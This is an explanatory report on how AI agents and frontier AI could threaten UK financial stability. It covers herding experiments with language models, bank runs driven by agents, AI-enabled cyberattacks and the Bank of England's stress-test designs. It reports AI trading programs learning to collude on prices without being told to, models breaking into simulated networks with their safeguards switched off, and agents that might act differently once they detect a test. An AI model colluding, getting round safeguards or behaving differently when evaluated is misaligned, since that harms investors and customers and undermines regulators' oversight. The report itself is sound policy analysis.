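Economists have turned to laboratory markets because there is so little real trading by agents to observe. Their results conflict, partly because they define "herding" differently. Regulators use the word when many investors make the same trade at the same time, while many economists use it only when an investor sets aside private information to follow everyone else.

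A simple market shows the difference. A share is equally likely to be worth £100 or nothing, and each trader in turn receives a private tip that is right 70% of the time. The first two traders buy. Others infer that their tips were favourable, and the price rises to about £84. The third trader's tip is unfavourable. It cancels out one of the favourable tips, so the share is worth £70 to this trader, who should sell. If the third trader buys anyway because the first two did, that is herding.

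In 2025, economists had language models repeat classic experiments on herding in investment decisions. The models made more rational choices than the people in the original experiments, and relied mainly on their private information and much less on the market's direction. If investors took more of their advice from AI, there might be fewer bubbles.

However, when the economists explicitly told the models to maximise profit, the models herded when that was the best choice. In the example, herding would be the best choice if the price were slow to adjust and had reached only £60. The third trader should then buy despite the bad tip, because the share would still be worth £70 to them. Trading firms will presumably tell their agents to make money, so this less reassuring version of the experiment looks closer to how firms would use the models.

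A bigger problem in applying the result to markets is that each trader in the experiments has a private tip, whereas real agents may all be reading the same news. If 100 agents see the same inflation figure, draw the same sensible conclusion and sell, none of them has copied another or ignored its own information. Economists would not call this herding, but the Bank would still face 100 agents selling at once. Rational agents can therefore still have a high correlation in the formula above. The models' training data may also include descriptions of these famous experiments, in which case the models could partly be recalling the right answer.

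A second type of experiment lets the traders affect one another. In *Can Generative AI agents behave like humans?* (Del Rio-Chanona, Pangallo and Hommes, 2025), each language model's decisions influenced the market price, which then influenced the next decisions. Share markets often work like this, because people who expect a higher price buy, and so raise it. Suppose the true value of a share is £60, and its price each day is £3 plus 95% of the average forecast. If everyone forecasts £60, the price is £60. If everyone mistakenly forecasts £80, the price is £79, so their forecasts appear nearly right. But if only one forecaster in ten makes this mistake, the price is about £62, and that forecaster soon learns from the error.

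The models reproduced the broad patterns of human markets rather than behaving as perfectly rational forecasters, but their behaviour varied less than people's did. This lack of variety is the more worrying finding for the Bank, because differences between traders stop one trader's error from spreading to all of them. However, the experiment used a small laboratory market without borrowing or margin calls, and models have advanced a great deal since then. It can show that a mechanism exists, but not how strong it would be in the gilt market.

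In a study from April 2026, researchers placed 15 language models of different sizes and from different companies in a simulated market. The models showed a wide range of economic behaviour, which gives some reason to think that variety is possible. If that holds in practice, a market would be safer if its firms used many different models than if they all used the most popular one. Regulators would also have a reason to care about competition among AI developers. But models that behave differently in an ordinary simulated market might still behave alike in a real panic, when most of the news points the same way.

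Collusion is a separate danger. A study from the Wharton School, an American business school, simulated AI programs trading with one another, according to the Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网). The programs could gradually end up manipulating prices without communicating, just by responding repeatedly to each other's moves.

For example, suppose two programs buy and sell the same bond and profit from the gap between their buying and selling prices. If both keep the gap wide, each earns £10 a day. If one narrows its gap, it takes the other's customers and earns £15 that day, but the other narrows its gap the next day and each then earns £5 a day. Over ten days, each program earns £100 if both keep their gaps wide, while one that undercuts on the first day earns £15 + 9 × £5 = £60. A program that learns by trial and error may therefore stop undercutting, without being told to collude or making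 any agreement.

Investors would pay more to trade and prices would carry less information, but in calm times this would not be a crisis. It could become one if the programs had driven out other dealers and then all withdrew after a shock, which may be why Hall mentions collusion and liquidity together. The simulation cannot show how likely such a crisis is, because learning to collude takes many rounds, and in a real market new competitors arrive, customers go elsewhere and the news changes in the meantime.

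The Bank is also working on simulations, as Breeden told MPs in April. On 4 June 2026 the BIS announced *Project Logos*, in which agents based on language models act as portfolio managers in a simulated market. The Bank, Germany's Bundesbank and two centres of the BIS Innovation Hub, which develops technology for central banks, are running it. The BIS lists five aims: to observe the agents, compare them with simpler programs that follow fixed rules, find what makes their behaviour correlated, examine whether they amplify a shock, and try out ways of changing what they do.

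The comparison with rule-based programs can show whether the problem lies in the market or in the language models. If simple programs sell as much as language models, existing remedies may be enough. If the language models sell more, the researchers can change one thing at a time, such as the model, the instructions or the news that the agents receive, and see which change reduces the correlation. The partners plan a report on whether the approach works, but do not seem to have published results by early December. Even good results would describe agents that the researchers had built, which may behave differently from those that firms run with real money.

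### Payments and faster bank runs

AI agents may be used for payments before they are used for trading. So far, consumers and shops have mainly used them for recommendations, and a person still makes the payment. Technology companies, payment systems and merchants are working to automate that step, so that someone could ask an agent to "refill my fridge", one of Breeden's examples.

If the agent orders 40 litres of milk, it is unclear whether the customer, the shop, the bank or the AI developer should pay. Breeden listed questions like this among the biggest for regulators, along with how customers can safely consent to a series of purchases. She also feared that AI firms and payment systems would each develop their own standards, leaving customers of one unable to deal with another. The Bank is leading work on the next generation of the UK's retail payment systems and wants them to support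 payments by agents. The Treasury intends to consult on how the rules should change.

Rapid movements of deposits could threaten the financial system. According to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026), the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee (FPC) examined in its November 2026 report how widespread use of AI agents might speed up these movements and leave banks and regulators less time to respond.

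A hypothetical bank has £50 billion of deposits and £10 billion in cash and assets that it can sell quickly. If nervous customers withdraw £500 million a day, the bank has 20 days to find a buyer, borrow from the Bank of England or reassure customers. If AI agents manage £20 billion of the deposits and move half of it in a day, the bank's £10 billion is gone by the evening. It would then have to sell other assets in a hurry, and those sales could set off the kind of price falls that the SWES examines.

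Bank runs had become faster even without agents. Customers of Silicon Valley Bank, an American lender, tried to withdraw $42 billion in a single day in March 2023. Agents could let ordinary savers, who are usually slow to move their money, do so just as quickly, even without a panic. Agents that look every night for the best interest rate could drain a sound bank's deposits because a rival paid slightly more.

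However, a well-designed agent would account for the deposit insurance protecting its owner's savings, and might ignore a rumour that frightened people. Some financial institutions have restricted outside agents' access to customers' accounts. This probably slows sudden withdrawals, but it also helps banks keep customers who might move their money for a better rate, so it is hard to tell how much the restrictions are motivated by prudence.

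### The FPC's judgement in November 2026

Business Quarter reports that in November the FPC still considered the use of agents limited in functions that matter to the whole financial system. The FPC wanted safeguards to develop as firms gave agents more authority and independence. Its estimate of present use has therefore changed little since March, when it found that agents did not yet endanger the system, but it has given far more attention to what could come next.

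The FPC considered accountability, liability and compensation unresolved for payments. Firms will also need to be able to tell which system started a transaction, whom it represented and what it was allowed to do. Similar records would be useful in trading, because without them nobody could tell afterwards whether agents had caused a crash, or apply a kill switch to agents alone.

Other regulators are working on firms' own controls. The FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), published a few days before the FPC's report, sets out expectations for firms, technology providers and social media platforms that develop or deploy agents in financial services. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation internationally, has drawn up 12 practices for adopting AI responsibly, and the Bank contributed to them. The practices cover management oversight, model governance and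 testing, and incident handling.

Such controls should reduce the number of agents that malfunction or exceed their instructions. They would do less to prevent agents that work properly from selling at the same time, and the FPC noted that the harm could arise even when each system does what its owner intended.

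## AI-enabled cyberattacks and the operational stress test planned for 2027

Besides the unintended damage that trading agents could do, attackers can use the same technology to do damage on purpose. In research by the Bank and the FCA, 88% of responding firms expected the cyber abilities of frontier AI to have a moderate or high impact on their risks over the next two years, according to Business Quarter. Firms were worried about cyberattacks even before the latest models. In a Bank survey from the first half of 2026, 82% of respondents put cyberattacks among the five biggest risks to the UK financial system.

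AI-enabled cyberattacks are the only one of the Bank's three main worries about AI for which it has confirmed a stress test involving firms.

### How a cyberattack can become a financial crisis

Most computer failures at financial firms do not threaten the whole system. The Bank of England's *Operational resilience in a macroprudential framework* lists some of the larger recent incidents. In 2023 attackers hit ION, which provides derivatives clearing services, and ICBC Financial Services, an American broker. In July 2024 an outage at Swift, the network that carries payment messages between banks, affected large payments in the UK and other countries. All three incidents caused problems well beyond one company, but none became a financial crisis. The FPC worries most about incidents that stop "vital services", which the Bank defines as payments, clearing and settlement, deposits and lending,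 insurance, and the activities that keep markets working.

Shared suppliers make it more likely that many firms will lose such a service together. Suppose ten banks each rent computers from a different company, and each company has a 1% chance of a serious failure in any year. At least one bank will have trouble about once a decade, but the other nine will usually be working. If all ten banks use the same company, trouble comes once a century on average, but it hits all ten at once. Each bank's own risk is unchanged, but when the supplier fails, no bank is left to make the others' payments. This could happen without an attack on the supplier, which might shut down a service as a precaution. The ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) describes a similar weakness in the euro area, which relies heavily on a small cluster of outside providers.

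A cyberattack that halts payments can leave financially sound firms short of cash. For example, an insurer sells £100 million of bonds and plans to use the money to meet a margin call that afternoon. If an attack stops the sale from settling, the bonds and cash do not change hands, so the insurer still owns the bonds but lacks the cash for the margin call. It must borrow £100 million at short notice or sell something else through a system that still works. Fifty firms in the same position would need £5 billion, and their sales could push down prices in a market that the attack did not disrupt. Bank capital is little help because it cannot restart a broken service.

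Uncertainty makes all of this worse. During an attack, nobody knows at first how far the attackers have got or which records they have changed, so lenders may ask for more collateral, firms may hoard cash, traders may avoid anyone who might not be able to pay, and savers may withdraw their deposits. False data can be more dangerous than missing data, because a bank will notice if it cannot open its accounts but may keep paying the wrong people if its records contain false account numbers.

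The last danger is that a firm causes an outage itself by installing a faulty patch, a small update meant to correct a flaw in its software. A faulty CrowdStrike update caused an outage in 2024. Suppose a bank installs 200 patches a month and one in every thousand causes an outage, so that it has about one outage every five months. If AI tools find ten times as many flaws and the bank patches them all, it will have two outages a month, or four if rushing doubles the error rate. The bank could leave the less serious flaws for later, but it would first have to work out which those are, and attackers could use them in the meantime.

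### What decides whether attackers or defenders gain more

According to the Bank of England, the FPC said in July that the danger frontier AI poses to the financial system would depend on how much further the models improve, how quickly attackers get hold of them, and how quickly firms find and fix their weaknesses.

Better models help both attackers and defenders, but they help attackers more, because an attacker needs only one overlooked flaw while a firm has to deal with all of them. Suppose a bank has 1,000 unfixed flaws, and attackers have a 0.1% chance of finding and exploiting each one in a given month. If the chances are independent, attackers have a 63% chance of getting in through at least one. If the bank fixes 900 of the flaws, the chance falls to about 10%. But if better models then make attackers ten times as likely to exploit each remaining flaw, the chance goes back up to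 63%.

For now, attackers have limited access to the best models. Developers keep secret the files needed to run them, block harmful requests, and offer the most dangerous abilities only to trusted customers. The Bank expected these barriers to delay misuse rather than prevent it. Attackers can steal access or get around the safeguards, and models become cheaper to run over time. Developers of open-weight models publish the files, so anyone can run and alter them. These models may be only four to eight months behind the best closed ones, and their safeguards are often easy to remove. In June, cybersecurity agencies from the "Five Eyes" countries (the UK, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned that the cyber abilities of frontier AI were developing over months, not years.

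How quickly a firm can defend itself depends on much more than finding flaws. It must check that a reported flaw is real, judge how serious it is, find every system that contains it, and give it to the right team. That team must then write or obtain a patch, test it and install it without breaking anything. Attackers can skip most of these steps. If AI cuts the time to find a flaw from ten days to one, but the other steps still take 30 days, the firm's total falls only from 40 days to 31. Old technology and many outside suppliers slow the later steps further.

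The FPC then described three ways in which these factors might combine. They are illustrations rather than forecasts.

| Scenario | Attack and defence | Unfixed flaws | Main danger to the financial system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best case | Models gain little attacking ability, it spreads slowly, and defenders adapt in time | Broadly stable | Constant patching, outages from bad patches, and dependence on a few AI companies |
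| Middle case | Models improve but cannot reliably attack well-defended targets by themselves; large firms adapt better than small ones | No rapid rise at the large firms | Trouble at a shared supplier, or in energy or telecoms, hits several firms at once |
| Worst case | Models improve quickly, attackers soon get them, and firms adapt too slowly | Sharp rise | Many firms suffer attacks or rush out untested patches together, disrupting payments, trading and settlement |

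The number of unfixed flaws can rise sharply even if firms fall only slightly behind in fixing them. If a bank learns of 150 flaws a week but fixes only 120, it has about 1,560 more unfixed flaws after a year. Suppliers could have the same problem and might be unable to help all their customers at once.

Even in the best case, firms would have to permanently move staff and money from new products to patching. Those that relied on the same few AI companies for their defences would also have more suppliers in common. The Bank expected more frequent patching and more errors in all three cases.

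### What changed between July and December

The July report relied mainly on tests by the AI Security Institute in the spring. The institute had found that the newest models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could carry out multi-step attacks that would take skilled people days. GPT-5.5 took under 11 minutes to finish one task that would take an expert about 12 hours. The newest models were also the first to defeat both of the institute's harder simulated company networks, though these were small and had no defenders. The Bank therefore said that nobody had shown a model reliably breaking into a well-defended company.

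Defenders had begun to benefit too. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fixed 423 bugs in one month, around 20 times its usual number. By 22 May Anthropic had used Mythos Preview to identify 23,019 possible flaws in free, open-source software, and had reported 1,596 of them, about 7%, to the people who maintain it. Some of the rest may be false alarms, but the gap suggests that much human work remains after a model finds a possible flaw.

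The limits that reassured the Bank in July had weakened by December. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*, published on 1 December 2026, the AI Security Institute reported that these two OpenAI models had compromised its most difficult simulated company network, without human help, in every completed run. The network was well protected, and the institute had not planted any weaknesses in it. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168, which undermines the argument that poorer attackers could not afford the best models.

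The test was still easier than a real attack. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, and a mistake in the set-up gave the models more access at the start than the institute had intended. Nobody was defending the network, whereas a bank's security staff might notice an intruder and shut it out.

On 24 November the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cybersecurity agency, reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI tools, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). Attackers were using cheap open models and illicitly resold access to other models. The NCSC found that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before but not new in kind, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them. On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement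 that unreleased models had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, though they saw no immediate threat to the public.

The FPC's best case, as written, now looks unlikely because it required attackers' abilities to improve and spread slowly, and neither has happened. The middle case fits the evidence better. Attackers have useful models, but most of what they do with them still fails against careful firms. Whether things get worse probably depends most on the third factor, the speed of defence. The NCSC's finding on this is only partly reassuring, because it covers organisations of every kind, and the few attacks that good practice would not have stopped could include those that matter most to a bank. Good practice is also harder than it sounds, and as recently as 2025 authorised testers were finding passwords in spreadsheets at banks.

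### The official response in 2026

On 15 May, the Bank, the FCA and the Treasury issued a joint statement, their first major public step after the release of Mythos. They urged firms to act in areas such as governance and strategy, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *BoE, FCA and HM Treasury publish joint statement on frontier AI models* (2026). In the text published by the FCA, the authorities wrote that current models' cyber abilities already exceeded what a skilled practitioner could achieve, at greater speed and lower cost. They said boards should understand the risk well enough to decide what to spend on it, for instance on replacing systems that their makers no longer support. They also said firms should fix flaws faster, keep track of outside software, limit who can reach their systems, and be able to recover quickly.

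In June the Cross Market Operational Resilience Group (CMORG), which the Bank chairs jointly with the banking trade body UK Finance, issued more detailed guidance with help from the NCSC.

None of this created new rules, but the existing ones may have become more demanding. Firms must already be able to keep their important services going in "severe but plausible" scenarios. In a letter to the Treasury Committee on 9 July, Bailey (2026) wrote that faster, larger and more complex attacks would raise the bar for what counts as severe but plausible. A recovery plan that satisfied a bank's supervisor in 2025 might therefore no longer be good enough.

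Bailey also wrote that the Bank was considering whether to expect stronger recovery plans for the most critical systems. One option is to rebuild a system from blank machines in an isolated place, which takes longer than restoring a backup but is safer if the attackers may have tampered with the backup. Another is a "stand-in facility" that provides a minimum level of service while the main system is down. It might, for instance, let customers withdraw £50 a day even when their exact balance is unavailable. Both would be expensive to build and sit idle most of the time, so a bank might be reluctant to pay for them unless its rivals did too. The Bank is also considering whether firms should do more of this work together.

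Later in July the Bank launched the Frontier AI Information Sharing Forum, where large UK-based banks and the companies that run payment and trading systems share what they have learned about defending themselves with frontier AI. The FCA, the Treasury and the NCSC also take part. The Bank of England's *Frontier AI Information Sharing Forum (FAISF)* (2026) states that the forum's publications impose no new expectations on firms. One article, the Bank of England's *Frontier AI*, is about "harnesses", the software that connects a model to a firm's systems and limits what it can do there.

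In July the Bank was worried about smaller firms, which have fewer specialists and less money for constant patching. They can read the forum's articles but do not attend its discussions, and the forum's members are the firms most likely to manage without it. The FPC thought shared tools might help smaller firms, and welcomed a plan by GCHQ, the UK's signals intelligence agency, for a national defence system that would use advanced AI.

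Bailey's letter to the G20 on 31 August, written as chair of the Financial Stability Board, covered cyber risk as well as AI valuations. *New AI models pose risk to global financial system* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports his warning that the risks of frontier AI "will not respect national borders". The UK has reason to seek help abroad because its banks share suppliers with banks in other countries, and foreign companies control access to the best models. The letter is not binding, but its recipients include the United States, where Anthropic and OpenAI are based.

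In October CMORG ran a simulation in which a global cloud computing provider failed. These simulations, known as SIMEX, let firms and authorities practise working together. In the 2024 exercise, an infrastructure failure was so serious that the whole sector had to shut down and restart, according to the Bank of England's *SIMEX 24* (2024). The Bank aligned the October scenario with its current CORST, so firms could rehearse their response in the simulation and study the wider consequences in the stress test. As far as the published descriptions show, neither began with a frontier AI attack, but a cloud failure would look much the same to a bank whatever caused it.

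In November, the Bank, the PRA and the FCA opened a consultation on how firms should manage cyber risk, which runs until 26 February 2027. The draft guidance explains how existing requirements apply and adds no rules. It advises boards to take responsibility for cyber risk themselves (Shepherd, *Financial watchdogs urge banks to bolster cyber resilience*, 2026). The regulators also published non-binding practices on AI that month, and warned that AI was shortening the time between the discovery of a flaw and an attack that uses it (Financial News, *UK regulators warn AI is shrinking the time firms have to patch*, 2026).

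Regulators also asked how to recover the cost of overseeing critical suppliers such as cloud companies, with replies due by 19 January 2027 (Financial News, *Regulators seek views on how to recover cost of overseeing cloud providers*, 2026). This oversight should help with the largest suppliers, but in the FPC's middle case the trouble could come through smaller ones. The Bank has acknowledged that some important suppliers may fall below the regime's threshold.

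In July the Bank of England told firms to start planning their move to new forms of cryptography, mainly because future quantum computers could break current ones. At a meeting with the industry in November, it stressed the need for speed (Clancy, 2026, *Bank of England warns UK firms to act now on quantum security*). On 2 December regulators urged banks and insurers to make contingency plans for weaknesses in cryptography, because advances in AI had made the timetable less certain. They did not change the deadlines for the move (Business Quarter, 2026, *Regulators urge banks to prepare for encryption risks*).

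The authorities also planned an exercise for themselves in December, to practise coordinating their responses to several frontier AI incidents at once. If attackers hit two banks, a payment system and a software supplier on the same morning, for example, the Bank might want to restore the payment system first. The FCA might be more concerned about customers who cannot access their money, and the NCSC might want everything to stay off until its experts know how the attackers got in. These priorities would all be reasonable, but the authorities would have little time to reconcile them during a real attack.

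### What the 2022 and 2024 cyber stress tests found

The Bank has run cyber stress tests since before frontier AI was much of a concern. In 2025 it widened them to other kinds of disruption and renamed them CORSTs. Their starting point is a standard the FPC set in March 2021, under which the financial system should be able to make payments by the end of the day they are due.

In the 2022 test's scenario, an attacker helped by a malicious employee changes payee details at two firms at the same time, and the firms discover this outside working hours. Large and smaller firms worked through the scenario on paper, and the Bank told them to assume that the attack had succeeded. It wanted to know how quickly they could work out what had happened, and what would follow if they missed the payment deadline, so it did not examine their defences.

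The test led the FPC to revise its standard in March 2023. Participants' answers supported the view that recovering by the end of the day could sometimes do more harm than waiting, because a bank that rushes to restart with false records will send more money to the wrong people. A bank might also be unable to recover until a payment system or supplier had done so. The revised standard allows for both cases.

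Waiting is easier if it does not harm customers. Breeden and Mackinnon (2023), in *Thematic findings from the 2022 cyber stress test*, suggested that banks prepare to extend overdrafts or provide emergency cash. If a £2,000 salary fails to arrive on a Friday, for example, a £2,000 overdraft until Monday lets the customer pay the rent. They also told firms to practise sending payments through other systems, check those systems had enough capacity, and find reliable copies of the correct data in advance. Firms needed ways to make joint decisions at night and at weekends, and public messages they could adapt quickly.

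The 2024 test focused on wholesale services, particularly settlement. It had three versions: a suspected attack on the accuracy of settlement data, a confirmed attack, and a longer one. Banks played the firms that provide the service, while representatives of insurers and building societies described the effects on customers. *Thematic findings from the 2024 Cyber Stress Test* (Mackinnon and Benjamin, 2025) reports that participants modelled disruption well and had good recovery plans. But most lacked a mature understanding of the FPC's standard and of how their own decisions could cause wider instability.

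Some banks would have stopped all transactions, partly because they would later have to match every transaction made by hand with the main records. They also mistakenly thought that FCA rules on treating customers fairly prevented them from prioritising some payments over others. The FCA clarified that prioritising the payments that matter most for financial stability was unlikely to break the rules, and that rigidly processing payments in order of arrival was more likely to.

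Credit was a harder problem. Customers whose trades did not settle would need to borrow, and the banks could lend to them for a time. But the banks did not know enough about their customers' finances to be sure of meeting that demand in a long disruption. The first SWES found a similar mismatch in the gilt repo market.

The 2024 test also showed how hard it is to decide when to disconnect from a firm under attack. A bank that cuts its links with an infected settlement system protects itself and everyone connected to it, but loses the workarounds that might have kept the most important payments moving. Reconnecting also takes time, because the other firms will want an outside expert to confirm that the system is safe. Participants acknowledged that this could take longer than their own limits on disruption and the FPC's standard allow. Mackinnon and Benjamin encouraged firms to find out whether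 they could keep a reduced connection open instead of choosing between a full connection and none.

These findings were useful, but the published letters describe them in general terms, without recovery times or the number of firms that would miss the payment deadline. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the sector improved between 2022 and 2024. If the Bank reports on the 2027 test in the same way, that will limit how much the public learns from it.

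### The frontier AI scenario for 2027

The Bank confirmed in its Financial Stability Report of 26 November that the 2027 CORST will include a frontier AI scenario. The test will assess how AI-related disruption could affect financial stability, and how firms and the wider sector would respond and restore services, Business Quarter reports.

Much else about the test is not yet public, including which firms will take part, which services will fail, and whether the cause will be an attack, a rushed patch or the failure of an AI supplier. The Bank of England plans for its CORSTs to involve companies it does not regulate, as observers and advisers. AI developers or cloud companies could then help write the scenario or judge whether firms' answers are realistic.

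The 2022 test assumed that the attack had succeeded. Under that assumption, an attacker's use of AI matters because of what else goes wrong, since a bank with false payment records has the same problem whether a person or a model created them. In his July letter, Bailey wrote that future tests would probably need to give more weight to attacks on many firms at once, failures that spread through shared suppliers, and much less time to react.

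Recovery can take longer when an attack hits many firms at once. Suppose a firm needs a specialist team for three days to rebuild its systems, and the country has two such teams. If attackers hit two firms, as in the 2022 scenario, both are working again after three days. If they hit ten, the teams can rebuild only two at a time, and the last firms have to wait 15 days. Testing each firm separately would miss this delay, because each firm's recovery plan may be good as long as a team is available.

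The 2024 test produced a list of other ways to make a scenario harder. An outage can last longer, begin just before markets close, affect services that the public notices, or happen when markets are already volatile. The first backup can also fail. An attack at machine speed could plausibly combine several of these, but if a scenario included all of them, firms might learn little except that they would be overwhelmed.

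The bigger difficulty is that the scenario could be out of date by the time the findings are published. The Bank launched the current CORST in April 2026 and plans to publish its findings in summer 2027. If the next one takes as long, its findings might not appear until the middle of 2028. The AI Security Institute's hardest simulated network was unbeaten at the start of 2026 but was beaten later that year, so a scenario written in early 2027 could look mild by mid-2028. The Bank can reduce this problem by describing the damage rather than the attacker's tools. A week without settlement at six banks would be as bad in 2028 as in 2027, whichever model caused it. The Bank could also share findings with participants as they emerge, before the final report.

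A CORST and a SWES would examine different parts of the same event. Suppose an attack stops the settlement of gilt trades for three days. In a CORST, firms would work out which trades to process by hand, whether to disconnect, how to find clean data, and how much credit to offer customers in the meantime. In a SWES, pension schemes, hedge funds and insurers would say what they would sell or borrow because their cash had not arrived.

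The two overlap, because the 2024 cyber test also considered shortages of cash, forced sales and loss of confidence, but it treated them mainly as consequences to contain by keeping services going. Unlike the first SWES, it did not show participants their combined sales and run a second round. The frontier AI scenario could therefore show, for example, that firms would take ten days to restore a service without showing how far gilt prices would fall in that time. It also would not show what trading agents would do in a market where all computers were working normally.

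## Designing a system-wide AI test: the choice open since October 2026

A SWES could follow the forced selling that the 2027 CORST is likely to leave out. But as of early December 2026, the Bank of England seems to have said nothing publicly about the subject of its next SWES. Business Quarter's accounts of the November Financial Stability Report describe the frontier AI scenario for the CORST, the authorities' own exercise in December and the FPC's worries about AI agents, but no new SWES. Press coverage of Andrew Bailey's and Jonathan Hall's warnings about AI that month doesn't mention one either. The Treasury Committee held its hearing on financial stability in July, three months before the idea became public.

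This silence is only weak evidence that the Bank has dropped the idea. The FPC backed the private markets SWES in the Bank of England's December 2025 report, the month the exercise began and about a year after the first SWES ended. The private markets exercise, by contrast, is still running. In October it was in the final stages of its first round, according to Claims Journal, and the Bank plans to publish the final report in the first half of 2027.

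If the Bank kept to the same spacing, it would publish its findings on AI in autumn 2029. This assumes that it finishes the private markets exercise in spring 2027, waits a year, and then spends 17 months on the AI test, as it did on its first exercise. Even if it began the AI test as soon as the private markets exercise ended, it would not publish the findings until autumn 2028.

### From the opening shock to the findings

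The Bank has not published an outline of an AI test. The steps and three designs below are analysis based on its first two exercises, not Bank plans.

The private markets SWES began with several months of data collection, partly so that the Bank could write a scenario that would trigger the reactions it most wanted to study. An AI test would need the same, because the Bank would have to know how much each firm had lent to AI companies, which of their shares it owned, and how much of these loans and shares it held indirectly through funds. The Bank would also want to know which AI models firms use to trade or manage risk.

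The next choice is the opening shock. In its July report, the Bank of England named four factors that will shape how AI affects financial stability: whether companies can build the infrastructure, whether investors will pay for it, what the models can do, and how quickly businesses and households adopt them. A disappointment in any of these could bring AI shares down, but who bore the losses would depend on which it was. A shortage of new chips, for instance, would make existing chips more valuable, which would protect a lender that had taken them as security. If businesses were slow to adopt AI, the chips would lose value along with the shares.

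The speed of a market fall matters as much as its size. In the Bank's July scenario, US shares fall by 45% over six quarters, or about 3.3% a month. Most borrowers could adjust to that without a panic. But hedge funds that borrow against gilts often do so for a week or less, and a fall of 20% in ten days could leave them with margin calls to meet by the next morning. Many data centre loans, by contrast, do not fall due for years. A single scenario might therefore need daily prices for the first fortnight and yearly figures after that.

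The Bank must also decide what to hold fixed. In the private markets scenario, it told firms to assume that exchange rates between the pound, the dollar and the euro stayed the same, and that the Bank's usual lending facilities stayed open. For AI, the most important assumption might be whether central banks would cut interest rates after a crash. In November, some US policymakers were floating a rise of half a percentage point in December, according to Central Banking's *ECB and FOMC highlight financial stability risks from AI bubble* (2026). If inflation were high when AI shares fell, firms would have to plan for a crash without rate cuts.

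The participants would include banks, hedge funds, insurers, pension schemes and the funds that lend to data centres. Many of the lenders are American, and the Bank cannot compel them to take part. But foreign firms do volunteer. Five of the 11 banks in the private markets exercise are American, as are several of the largest fund managers, according to the Bank's list.

The Bank could ask cloud and AI companies when their debts fall due, which data centre leases they could cancel, and how long they would take to restore a failed model, but it would have little reason to ask which bonds they would sell. It could also ask how many trading firms use the same model. AI companies might refuse to name their customers, but a total would be enough for most purposes.

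The Bank could then ask the financial firms questions such as these:

- How much would you lose on AI companies, and on other companies that depend on them?
- What would you sell to raise cash, in what order, and how soon?
- Whose money are you counting on, and have they agreed to provide it?
- Which of these decisions would an AI system make or recommend, and who could overrule it?
- At what price would you start buying, and would you have the cash?

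The second round would deal with conflicting answers. For example, five private credit funds might each plan to sell £2 billion of data centre loans to insurers, while the insurers said they would buy only £3 billion in total. The Bank would tell the funds that £7 billion had no buyer and ask what they would do instead. Some might try to borrow from their banks, and others might sell shares or government bonds. The Bank would check whether those markets could absorb the extra sales.

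After the test, the Bank would publish totals rather than results for named firms. The most useful totals would probably show, for each market, how much firms wanted to sell and how much others were willing to buy. The Bank could also list the plans that conflicted and estimate how large a shock it took to stop a market working.

### Three possible designs

| | Fall in AI company values | Herding agents | Market fall with a cyber incident |
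|---|---|---|---|
| Opening event | Investors lose faith in AI profits | Surprising news reaches many trading agents at once | Shares fall, then an attack stops some trades from settling |
| Main participants | Banks, hedge funds, insurers, pension schemes, lenders to AI companies | Firms with trading agents, dealers, AI suppliers | Banks, funds, insurers, central counterparties, cloud companies |
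| What firms must work out | Their losses and what they would sell | What their agents would do | How to pay and raise cash while systems are down |
| Purpose of the second round | To show which planned sales have no buyer | To feed the agents' own trades back into prices | To show who is waiting for whose payment |
| Main weakness | Much of the lending is outside the UK | Few agents trade today | Two complicated shocks at once |

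A **fall in AI company values** would be the easiest to prepare, because Bank staff have already worked out the economic effects. The Bank would still need to find out how investors would react, including in the government bond markets, which the July scenario assumed would keep working. The Bank already asks hedge fund managers how large a loss they would accept before cutting their positions.

Those limits can turn a small difference in the shock into a large one in the outcome. For example, three big funds might sell everything once share prices have fallen by 10%, 15% and 20% respectively, with each fund's selling lowering prices by another 5 percentage points. A fall of 9% would trigger no sales. A fall of 10% would make the first fund sell, which would take the total to 15% and make the second fund sell, which would take it to 20% and make the third sell too, leaving prices 25% lower.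 A test that used only a 9% shock would miss this, so the Bank would learn more by trying several sizes.

The test of **herding agents** would differ most from anything the Bank has done, because people cannot reliably say what an agent would do. Firms could instead run copies of their agents on simulated prices and news and send the resulting orders to the Bank, which would calculate new prices and send them back. This exchange would repeat perhaps hundreds of times, rather than twice.

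A system-wide test would have to compare the agents over the same simulated days. If two agents each sell on 30 days out of 100, and their decisions are unrelated, they would both sell on about nine of those days by chance. If they sell together on all 30, they behave like a single trader twice the size. Neither firm could discover this from its own results. But 100 ordinary days might not include a panic, so the Bank would need to simulate many crises to see whether the agents became more alike under pressure. A language model might also detect that the exercise is a test and behave differently.

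Combining a market fall with a cyber incident would challenge one of the most reassuring findings of the first SWES, that non-banks met about £80 billion of their needs over ten days by pledging securities. That works only if the securities can move between firms. If non-banks had pledged about £8 billion each day, a three-day settlement failure would have held up about £24 billion. They would have had to find other ways to pay, or pay late.

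It may be reasonable to assume two disasters at once, because they might well be related. If they were unrelated and each happened in one year out of 50, both would happen in the same year only once in 2,500 years. But attackers can choose to strike when markets are already in trouble, and the Bank noted in July that geopolitical tensions could bring cyberattacks at the same time as other stresses. The release of one very capable and cheap AI model could also give attackers a new tool and make investors doubt the companies that sell more expensive ones.

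The first design looks the most practical for a test that begins in 2027 or 2028, because it concerns debts that already exist. The second depends on agents that few firms yet allow to trade, though the Bank could include some questions about AI systems in the first design with little extra work. It could also add a short settlement failure in Round 2, once firms had worked out how they would respond to the market fall alone.

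### The climate test of 2021

The Bank has tested an unfamiliar risk before. In June 2021 it launched the Climate Biennial Exploratory Scenario, in which the largest UK banks and insurers estimated their losses from climate change over 30 years under three scenarios. Governments acted early to cut emissions in the first, acted late and abruptly in the second, and adopted no new policies in the third, where warming reached about 3.3°C.

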